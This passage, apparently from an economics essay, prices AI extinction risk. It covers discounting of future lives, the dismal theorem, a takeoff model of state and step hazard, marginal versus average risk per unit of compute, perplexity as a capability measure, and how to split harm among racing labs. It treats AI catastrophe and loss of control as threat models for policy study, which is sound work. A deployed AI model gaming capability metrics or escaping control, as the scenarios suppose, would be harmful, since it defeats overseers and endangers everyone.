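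The difficulty returns if many models each add the same risk. Ten thousand of them would bring the total risk to about 1%. At $10 per American for each model, the total cost would be $100,000 per American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. A charge on one more model can still be right if regulators recalculate it as the total risk changes.

Chevalier and Lashkari both question whether extinction is simply the sum of individual deaths, and that question remains even when the probabilities are small. A worker who accepts a dangerous job risks one life, knowing that family, friends and country will carry on. Extinction would end those too, and a wage premium does not reflect that loss.

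Chevalier tests the assumption against what governments spend on asteroid defence. By a rough estimate, an asteroid had a 2.4 in a million chance each year of destroying the United States or a substantial part of it, and American spending of about $3 billion halved that risk. Over ten years, this reduces the risk by 12 in a million. Dividing the cost by that reduction and by 340 million people gives an implied value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

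The estimate is too low in one respect, because it counts city-destroying asteroids as if they would kill every American. Leaving those asteroids out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the VSL. But spending may be low even if people care about extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge such small probabilities and countries may hope to benefit from each other's spending. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all.

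## Counting future generations and discounting

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the births of everyone who would have come later. The $82 billion cost of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts only the deaths. Jones's equation includes future generations by changing the value of surviving from *V* to *V* + *W*, where *W* is the weight society gives to their welfare.

A simple case gives an idea of its size. Suppose that without the catastrophe the world's population would stay at 8.2 billion forever and everyone would live to 80. About 102.5 million people would then be born each year. Jones values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, who has half as many years left, which makes $20 million at the US value of a statistical life (VSL). One year's births are therefore worth $2,050 trillion, and

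***W* = $2,050 trillion ÷ *r***

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. Dividing by *r* adds up the whole endless series of later births, each marked down according to how far away it is. The table shows the cost of a one-in-a-million chance of losing them.

| Discount rate | Weight of a life that begins in 100 years | Cost of losing future lives | Total with present lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives not counted | 0% | $0 | $82 billion |
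| 3% | 5% | $68 billion | $150 billion |
| 1% | 37% | $205 billion | $287 billion |
| 0.1% | 90% | $2,050 billion | $2,132 billion |

A lower VSL would shrink present and future lives in the same proportion, so the ratios between the rows would not change.

Jones tries one value of *W* above zero, which counts as many future people as are alive now. In the stable-population case, this value matches a discount rate of 1.25% and triples the loss. The best safety budget rises proportionally less, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

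### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually build the rate from Ramsey's formula:

***r* = ρ + η × *g***

Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If people in 2100 are much richer than we are, a dollar of damage will hurt them less, so the second term, η*g*, discounts it. According to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), EPA's 2% starting rate for carbon uses a ρ of 0.20% and an η of 1.24. Those values imply growth of about 1.45% a year.

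AI could push *g* far above that. Growiec and Prettner argue that if machines could do all economically valuable work, growth might approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. With EPA's parameters and 20% growth, the discount rate would be 25%. A loss of $100 in 30 years would count as 12 cents today, compared with $55 at a 2% rate.

This makes sense for property damage but is misleading for deaths, because richer people will also pay more to stay alive. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, it also grows by 20% a year during the boom, which cancels most of the discounting and leaves a net rate of between 4% and 5%. An analyst who discounts at 25% but holds the VSL at $10 million is assuming, probably by accident, that people wouldn't pay more to survive as they got richer.

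The weight given to future lives therefore depends heavily on ρ. At a ρ of 3%, one life today counts as much as about 2.6 million lives five centuries from now. Measurements of impatience don't help much in choosing a better value. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Neither figure measures how much people care about strangers who will live after them.

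Climate economists have argued for two decades over how to set the discount rate. The Stern Review, a British government report of 2006, used a rate well below the market return on capital, and the Yale economist William Nordhaus objected that this exaggerated the harm from warming. *Discounting Nordhaus* replies that taking the rate from markets treats the preferences of people who own capital as society's preferences. The EPA is closer to Nordhaus's position, since its parameters reproduce the behaviour of interest rates.

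The Competitive Enterprise Institute essay that criticizes Ramsey's model warns AI economists against repeating the ethical mistakes of climate economics, and singles out a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating transformative technologies. ρ and η do contain ethical judgements, and a formula can make them look like measurements. But dropping the formula doesn't remove the judgements, because refusing to discount sets *r* at zero and ignoring future people sets *W* at zero, and both are ethical positions.

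### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Even someone with no pure time preference should discount future lives a little, because something other than AI might end humanity before those lives begin. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner calculate that a purely selfish person discounts by the yearly risk of dying plus the yearly risk of human extinction, since either would end that person's life. In a society with a stable population, new people replace those who die, so individual deaths don't add to the discount rate. If that society has no other reason to discount, its rate equals the yearly risk of extinction.

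If every person counts equally, population growth offsets part of the hazard. With a hazard of 1% a year and growth of 0.5%, the discount rate is about 0.5%, which roughly doubles *W*. If only the average welfare of the people alive at each date counts, growth makes no difference.

The hazard therefore affects the price through both the probability of catastrophe and the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, or about 0.1% a year, the rate in the table's last row. If the hazard were 1% a year, future lives would be worth a tenth as much. Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that people have less reason to protect the future the more dangerous they believe it to be.

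The paradox depends on the assumption that the hazard stays constant. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for 20 years and 0.1% afterwards, because people learn to build AI safely. The future lives in the one-in-a-million example are then worth about $1,700 billion, compared with $205 billion if the hazard stays at 1% forever. Two forecasters who agree on the risk this decade could therefore differ eightfold on the value of surviving it, because they expect different hazards later.

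### Whose lives belong in the sum

Longtermists, including Ord and William MacAskill, hold that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Their best-known argument has three premises: the future could contain an enormous number of people, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better. Jones credits longtermists with pointing out that there could be trillions of future people. A stable population would produce the first trillion in just under 10,000 years. Counting those trillion people at $20 million each, without discounting, raises the cost of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to about $20 trillion.

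Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters would not put up with this for long. Defenders of longtermism answer that counting future people equally doesn't settle how much a government may demand from present ones, just as counting foreigners equally doesn't oblige a country to give away everything it has. That is a good answer about how much to spend, but it is less useful for setting a price on AI, because a limit on what governments may demand of citizens doesn't reduce the harm from a developer's model.

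Shulman and Thornley's own case does not depend on counting future generations. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at a low VSL of $7 million. Discounting the whole benefit by ten years at 7%, a deliberately unfavourable rate, leaves $646 billion. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefit alone, $517 billion, exceeds the programme's cost.

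This approach leaves out what many people think would be the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley reply that this makes little difference in practice, because the measures that reduce extinction risk most would already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. For measures that would not pass, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, they would count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

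The first half of that reply works for a list of projects, where we only need to know that the benefits exceed the costs, but not for a marginal external cost, where we need to know the size of the loss. A training run expected to bring its developer and customers $500 billion would go ahead at a price of $82 billion but not at $2.1 trillion.

Willingness to pay is more promising because it turns an ethical dispute into a question that surveys can measure, but the answers may not be stable. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they added that future life would be much better than today's.

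On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the 8.2 billion people it kills, but it is not bad for people who are never conceived, because they never exist. *W* is then zero and the cost stays at $82 billion.

These views face a problem because large policies change who is born. Under a different policy, people meet different partners and have children at different times, so within a few generations the people alive are entirely different. If a policy harms only people who would have been better off under another policy, then ruining the climate of 2200 harms nobody alive in 2200, because none of them would have existed under the other policy. That would remove much of the case for pricing carbon.

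A more careful version counts the suffering of whoever does come to exist and gives no weight to people who never will. This version still supports a carbon price, but it treats future suffering as a reason against survival without treating future happiness as a reason for it, so it can rank an empty world above a flawed one. Setting *W* at zero is also appropriate only for extinction. If people permanently lost control of AI but survived, later generations would exist and might live badly, and the careful version would have to count their suffering.

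### When the expected loss has no limit

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes may be infinite. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1% chance, a $10 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance, and each further tenfold increase in the loss cuts the chance to a tenth. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so if there is no limit to how large the loss can be, the total grows forever. If each step cut the chance to a twentieth instead, the additions would halve each time and the total would never exceed $20 billion.

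*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gives a reason to fear the first pattern. Even if extreme outcomes are very rare, analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited experience. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence, including some very wide ones, gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme events falls slowly as they get worse. More data improves estimates of ordinary outcomes but helps little with extremes, because they hardly ever appear in it.

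Weitzman combined fat tails with the usual assumption that each lost dollar hurts more as people become poorer. As consumption falls towards zero, the harm from losing another dollar grows faster than the probability of reaching that level shrinks. There is then no upper limit on how much people would give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

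Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman capped the loss by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a floor, at which society in effect dies. The floor depends on a number resembling a VSL for civilization. If that number is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. With Weitzman's value of 2 for risk aversion (the same quantity as η), losing a dollar reduces welfare about 100 times as much at the lower floor as at the higher one. Weitzman thought 100 was probably much too low for civilization but had no way to measure the right figure.

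Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One of his two objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) is to the assumption that pain grows without limit. Under that assumption, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so the loss from even the worst outcome should be finite.

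The other objection is that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat. In Nordhaus's simplified version, a number *k* describes how quickly the probability falls as the loss of consumption gets worse, and the theorem fails if *k* + 1 is greater than risk aversion. Nordhaus estimated *k* from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all declines of more than roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for those of more than 70%. At a risk aversion of 2, both values keep the result finite.

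Those collapses are weak evidence about AI. Every country in the data still had survivors, and most could trade with neighbours or receive aid from them, which would not be true after a global catastrophe. Nordhaus doesn't claim to have ruled out the theorem in every case, and he lists "robotic enslavement" among the remote possibilities that deserve attention.

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) argues that removing the infinity is easy and solves little. Any cap on the loss or cut-off in the probabilities gives a finite result, but that result depends on where the analyst sets the cap or cut-off. This seems right for extinction, where choosing the cap largely means choosing whose lives to count. Multiplying a VSL by 8.2 billion people caps the loss at $82,000 trillion, and counting future lives at a discount rate of 0.1% raises the cap to $2.1 million trillion.

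### How many powers of ten

Shulman and Thornley list discount rates of 2% to 7% for US agencies. At those rates, counting a stable future population increases the loss from extinction by between 36% (at 7%) and 125% (at 2%). At 1% the loss more than triples, and at 0.1% it is about 25 times as large. With no discounting, counting the first trillion future people multiplies the loss by about 250, and counting ten trillion multiplies it by about 2,500. The same one-in-a-million risk costs $82 billion on a person-affecting view and, if ten trillion future people are counted, about $200 trillion on a longtermist one.

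## How much risk one more unit of compute or capability adds

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs $82 billion or more, but nobody has shown that one more model adds that much risk. The quickest estimate would divide a total risk, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade, by all the compute that developers will use in that decade, but this gives only the average risk per unit of compute. The marginal risk can be several times higher or lower than the average, or even negative.

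### From added hazard to added probability

If each of ten models independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 65%, not 100%. Hazards do add up, so it is easier to work out the cumulative hazard *H* that a unit adds and convert it to a probability at the end. The probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), and differentiating gives

**dP = e^(−H) × dH**

where dH is a small addition to the hazard and dP is the resulting change in probability. The factor e^(−H) equals 1 − P, the chance of getting through every other danger. One more danger changes the outcome only if the world survives the rest.

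The table shows the cost of an extra hazard of one in a million at different levels of total risk, if each one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs $82 billion.

| Total probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Added probability | Cost | Average probability per unit of hazard ÷ marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.99 in a million | $81 billion | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.90 in a million | $74 billion | 1.05 |
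| 25% | 0.288 | 0.75 in a million | $62 billion | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.25 in a million | $21 billion | 2.16 |

Even if every unit of development were equally hazardous, dividing a total probability of 75% by the number of units would overstate the risk added by one more unit by a factor of 2.2. With a total probability of 10%, the overstatement would be only about 5%.

The formula has the awkward implication that a developer's extra danger has a lower external cost when other developers are more reckless. The arithmetic is right, but the formula leaves out when a catastrophe happens. If the extra danger causes a catastrophe two years earlier than it would have happened anyway, everyone loses two years of life. If the value of a life is proportional to the years left, as Jones assumes, a 40-year-old would lose about a twentieth of that value.

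### Gan's takeoff model

Estimating dH requires a model of how development produces danger. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built one to study risk ceilings and used it again in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The model covers the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example, from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

In the model, compute doubles every six months, and developers put 50% of it into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that these uses compete for the same chips, so compute used for safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier.

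Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Its speed depends on the research compute and on how good the current model is at doing research:

speed of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(compute in capability research)

Quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed. With the same compute, the final model does research ten times as fast as the first. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half takes three.

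Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use. It depends on how capable the model is and builds up month by month, since a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. Step hazard comes from training a model stronger than any before it, which may behave in ways its developers did not foresee. This hazard grows with each unit of capability gained. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk.

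Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both kinds of hazard for every later model:

**hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress) × e^(−S)**

A year of safety research at the usual 5% share of compute adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts every later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

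At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A whole month at that final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe are the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of them, the 40% chance of catastrophe with outside limits on risk. Gan assumed the allocation of compute, the equal split between state and step hazard, and how hazard rises with capability. Even if all its numbers are wrong, the model is useful for showing how marginal and average risk differ.

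### One more point of capability

If we divide the capability range into 100 points, the cumulative hazard of 1.39 averages 0.0139 per point. But Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the range, three times as much as in the first half. If the hazard per point grows exponentially, it triples over each half of the range and so rises ninefold over the whole.

| Position in the takeoff | Hazard per point | Compared with the average | Added probability of catastrophe |
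|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0038 | 0.27 times | 0.10 percentage points |
| Average | 0.0139 | 1 | 0.35 percentage points |
| End | 0.0343 | 2.47 times | 0.86 percentage points |

Dividing 75% by 100 gives an average of 0.75 percentage points of risk per point of capability. This average is about eight times too high at the start and slightly too low at the end, so a uniform price based on it would overcharge the early models and undercharge the last ones.

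The ninefold rise follows entirely from the assumption that the second half of the range carries three-quarters of the hazard. If that share were nine-tenths, the last point would carry 4.4 times the average hazard. If it were half, every point would carry the same hazard.

These figures also count only the danger that arises while a developer crosses each point. But crossing the first point makes the second reachable. If nobody else would have gone further had the developer not crossed the first point, the marginal cost of crossing it includes some or all of the later danger. If a rival would have crossed it a week later, the marginal cost is much smaller.

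Near the end of the takeoff, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a developer that stopped one point short and kept its model in use would add as much hazard in two days as it would by crossing the final point. This result comes from Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because a top-expert AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continued afterwards, finishing would be much less attractive.

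### One more point of compute

Suppose developers put 51% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%. In Gan's model, they build the same AI models slightly sooner, with the last one arriving about 0.11 months, or three and a half days, earlier. The extra compute does harm only through that change in timing.

Gan measures the harm with the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard *H*. In the baseline it is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. This is the net of two effects. Arriving a month sooner adds about 10.8% because developers have learned less about safety by the time they build each model, but it removes about 2.6% because the world spends less time exposed to each one.

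One extra percentage point of compute therefore adds

0.083 a month × 0.11 months ≈ 0.009

to the cumulative hazard. The average is 1.39 ÷ 50, or 0.028 per percentage point, about three times as much. The gap is wider for probabilities. The extra point raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.23 percentage points, whereas dividing 75% by 50 gives 1.5, which is more than six times too high.

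The average is so misleading because most of the hazard would occur with or without the extra compute. Gan's results for other research shares when all developers move together show how uneven the effect is.

| Compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Probability added per extra percentage point of compute, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | |
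| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 4.6 percentage points |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.36 |
| 75% | 16 months | 79% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 15 months | 81% | 0.11 |

Each extra percentage point of compute shortens the takeoff by less than the one before, unlike the lake example, where each extra load of waste did more damage than the last. The first ten points shorten the takeoff by more than three years, while going from 75% to 95% shortens it by about a month.

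Falling marginal harm is a problem for a Pigouvian tax. A tax equal to the marginal harm at 50% would be low, because cutting research from 50% to 49% reduces harm only slightly. Developers might pay it and carry on, even if everyone would be much better off with research at 5%. Regulators therefore have to compare distant levels of research, such as 50% and 5%, as well as consider the harm from the next unit.

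The ratio of one-third depends on how long the full-speed takeoff lasts. If it lasted nine months instead of 18, one more point of compute would add about 12% of the average hazard, because fitting the same danger into fewer months makes each month of exposure worse. If it lasted 36 months, the figure would be about 57%. Lowering the full-speed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 25% cuts the hazard itself by about four-fifths but leaves the ratio at about a third.

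### When faster development is safer

The value of a month is positive in these examples because safety research uses the extra time to improve protection. If safety knowledge did not grow, the value would be negative at every research share in Gan's scenario. Slower development would go through the same steps, so the step hazard would not change, but the state hazard would rise because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

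In one example, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and delays the end of the takeoff by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In that case, the marginal external cost of speed is negative, and taxing speed would do harm.

The sign can also change during a single takeoff. Suppose developers pause for a month, continue safety research at the usual rate, and then resume exactly where they left off. The reduction in hazard is approximately

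safety knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − state hazard during the month

At the start of Gan's takeoff, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It falls as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep using, and new knowledge has less future hazard to reduce.

The effect of a pause on risk also depends on when it starts. If compute keeps growing during the pause, developers resume with more of it and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in Gan's scenario. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise it. These results depend on the assumption that crossing a given step is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous,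 catching up after a pause could cancel the benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general case for speed. They begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the sum, over all levels, of

hazard per year at that level × years spent there

If society spends 20 years at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.5% a year, that level contributes 0.1 to the total hazard. Doubling the speed of progress halves the contribution to 0.05. Acceleration may make next year more dangerous by bringing riskier technology sooner, but it reduces the total hazard by shortening the time spent at every level.

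Stopping development would not prevent catastrophe in this scenario, because any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain. Long-term survival is possible only if more advanced technology eventually makes the hazard fall towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it may, because richer societies have more to lose and can spend more on safety without much hardship. In one illustration, jumping ahead by ten years when the hazard is about 0.1% a year raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%. In the abstract of a 2025 version of the paper, they write that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

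The argument is weaker for step hazard. If the danger per year rises in proportion to speed, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the time, so the total danger stays the same. If the danger per year rises with the square of speed, doubling the speed doubles the total danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which acceleration is disastrous even though hazard depends on the level of technology. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time and the divisor represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

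The disagreement with Gan is therefore mainly about what makes the world safer. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows with time, so slower development allows more of it to accumulate before each dangerous step. In the argument for speed, safety comes from the technology and wealth that faster development brings sooner. AI safety researchers probably need both advanced models to study and time to run experiments, find mistakes and persuade developers to use the results.

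Gan's assumption seems more accurate for one more unit of frontier compute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a balanced acceleration of all technology, with policy that responds well to the danger. Extra compute for capability research at one company speeds up the source of the danger without speeding up regulation or other defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing particular technologies can reduce risk, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could make it safer to slow technology in general. Their work shows that an analyst can't assume the cost of speed is positive, but it doesn't show that the cost is negative for AI.

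Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that the choice is between risky paths, because humanity would still face some existential risk if it gave up superintelligence. If that background risk were 0.1% a year, a month of delay would add about 0.008%, a thousandth of the 8.3% that a month removes under Gan's value. Background risk would outweigh the benefit of delay only if safety research were achieving very little.

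### Choosing a unit to price

Compute is the easiest unit to count. Regulators can detect large data centres and, with more difficulty, tell whether they are being used for training or for serving customers. But the risk from a unit of compute changes as methods improve, since a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from the same computation. In Gan's scenario, compute grows eightfold over the takeoff while the speed of progress grows 28-fold, so a fixed price per FLOP would become increasingly too low for the risk.

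How the compute is used matters even more. Under Gan's equations, moving one percentage point of compute from serving customers to safety research lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.086, roughly nine times what one extra point of capability research adds. The estimate depends on Gan's assumption that a small amount of extra safety research is very productive. Still, a flat charge on compute would tax safety research, which reduces the risk, at the same rate as capability research, which increases it. Exempting safety research would encourage developers to relabel other work as safety research, which Gan notes is hard to tell from capability research.

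Compute also doesn't measure what developers learn or copy from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader in AI and assumes it would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To match that assumption, about 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from the spread of the leader's discoveries and 19% from its own research. Nobody has measured this share. If it is roughly right, the follower's compute is a poor guide to how fast it is advancing, while the leader's compute advances both countries' AI. Compute is an even worse measure when a finished model is copied, because someone who downloads the weights gets the model's capabilities without using any training compute.

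Capability is closer than compute to what makes a model dangerous, and it includes gains from better algorithms, but it is hard to measure. Gan's index has a clear start and end but no natural scale in between, so the size of one point depends on the equations in Gan's model. Stretching the upper part of the scale would change the ninefold rise in hazard per point, even though the AI stayed the same. Benchmarks have scales, but developers can train for them, and a test can't measure further progress once the best models have nearly completed it.

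In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

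Perplexity has some advantages as a unit for a price. It is a single number that changes smoothly, and because it measures a result, it would reflect a better algorithm that a count of FLOP would miss. In his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

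The last objection is especially serious if perplexity is used to set a price. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text. A charge on lower perplexity would leave those gains untaxed and encourage developers to pursue them. A charge based on tests of hacking, biology and AI research would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to decide how to weight the tests.

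Any measure of capability must also account for existing models. A model well behind the frontier may add little risk, since other developers have already reached its level. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publicly releasing a Mythos-level model would cause $18 billion a year in harm beyond what older models make possible. By their method, a model that is no more useful to criminals than those older ones, and no easier to obtain, would add nothing. But a lagging model can still be dangerous if its developer releases the weights or takes fewer precautions. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, so the follower could reach the same capability with less protection.

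Counting training runs or deployments requires no scale of capability, but it gives a small update the same weight as a major advance. Combining the counts with a measure of capability would work better. Step hazard would justify a charge when a developer trains a model more capable than any before it, and state hazard would justify a monthly charge for as long as the model stays in use, including inside the company. Both charges should fall as safety knowledge grows, so that a developer who waits for better safeguards pays less. Setting them would require knowing how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

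## Attributing risk to an individual developer

Suppose three companies each build nearly the same model within a few months of one another. If any one of them had stayed out, the same harm would have occurred slightly later. Each company's counterfactual contribution is therefore to bring the harm forward by a few months at most, yet together the three cause all of it. Developers use this problem, known as replaceability, to explain why they do not stop alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

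### Five ways to divide the harm

Suppose developer A releases a Mythos-level model in January, B releases an equivalent one in April, and C does so in July. Anterola and colleagues estimate that such a model adds $18 billion a year in cyber harm, or $1.5 billion a month. If criminals need only one such model, the later releases add no harm, and the total for the year is $18 billion. Without A, the total would be $13.5 billion, because criminals would have to wait until April. Without B or C, it would still be $18 billion.

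| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | $4.5 billion | $0 | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| Equal share | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| Market share, if sales split 60/30/10 | $10.8 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| Shapley value | $9.75 billion | $5.25 billion | $3 billion | $18 billion |
| Full liability | $18 billion | $13.5 billion | $9 billion | $40.5 billion |

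A developer's counterfactual contribution is the total harm minus the harm that would have occurred without that developer. Full liability charges each developer for all harm that occurs after its own release.

A developer's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every order in which the three could have joined. If C joined first, then B, then A, C would add $9 billion and the other two $4.5 billion each. If A joined first, it would add all $18 billion. A's average over the six possible orders is $9.75 billion. In this example, splitting each month's harm equally among the developers whose models were available that month gives the same answer.

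Equal shares, market shares and Shapley values add up to the actual harm, which is useful for a fund that compensates victims. Payments under a Pigouvian tax do not have to add up to the harm. For example, the plant on the lake made the right decision even though it paid more than the damage it caused.

To compare incentives, suppose each company would gain $5 billion from its release and nobody else would benefit. The total gain of $15 billion would be less than the harm, so it would be best if none of them released. Under the counterfactual rule, the outcome depends on what each company expects the others to do. If each expects the others to release, A pays $4.5 billion, B and C pay nothing, and all three release. If each expects the others not to release, the first to release would owe at least $9 billion, so none of them does. All the other rules in the table lead to no release.

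But those other rules fail in different cases. If A and B have already released and C would gain $2 billion, C's release adds no harm, but charging C an equal share of the harm or its Shapley value would deter it. If each company would gain $8 billion, the total gain of $24 billion exceeds the harm, but no company would release under full liability.

No rule can both collect the full $18 billion and charge each developer only for the harm it adds, because those added harms sum to $4.5 billion. The counterfactual rule is the right one for a single developer's decision when its rivals' plans are fixed, and it matches the definition of marginal external cost. A regulator who can set terms for all three developers should instead compare total harm with total benefit.

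Replaceability matters much less when each developer creates a separate danger. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own models, the total risk is 2.97%, and removing one developer lowers it by 0.98 percentage points, about a third of the total.

The overlap returns when the risks are very large. A comment on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* describes three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The probability of disaster is 89.28% with three developers, 86.4% with two and 72% with one. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, less than a tenth of a one-third share of the total risk.

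### Why laboratories race

Rivals also affect how fast each developer goes. Gan uses the takeoff model described above to study three competing laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of fixed value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Moving faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

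Consider whether to accept one more month of delay. If a common rule delays all three laboratories together, nobody's odds change and the only cost is interest, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Waiting is worthwhile if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25%. For a laboratory deciding alone, the threshold is 8.3%, made up of:

- 0.25% for the same interest.
- 0.50% because the laboratory's speed endangers all three businesses but it counts only its own loss. Since it ignores two-thirds of the danger, the safety gain must be three times as large before waiting pays. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
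- 7.5% for the worse odds of winning the prize.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the hazard externality or both. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
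| Contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, which removes both | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

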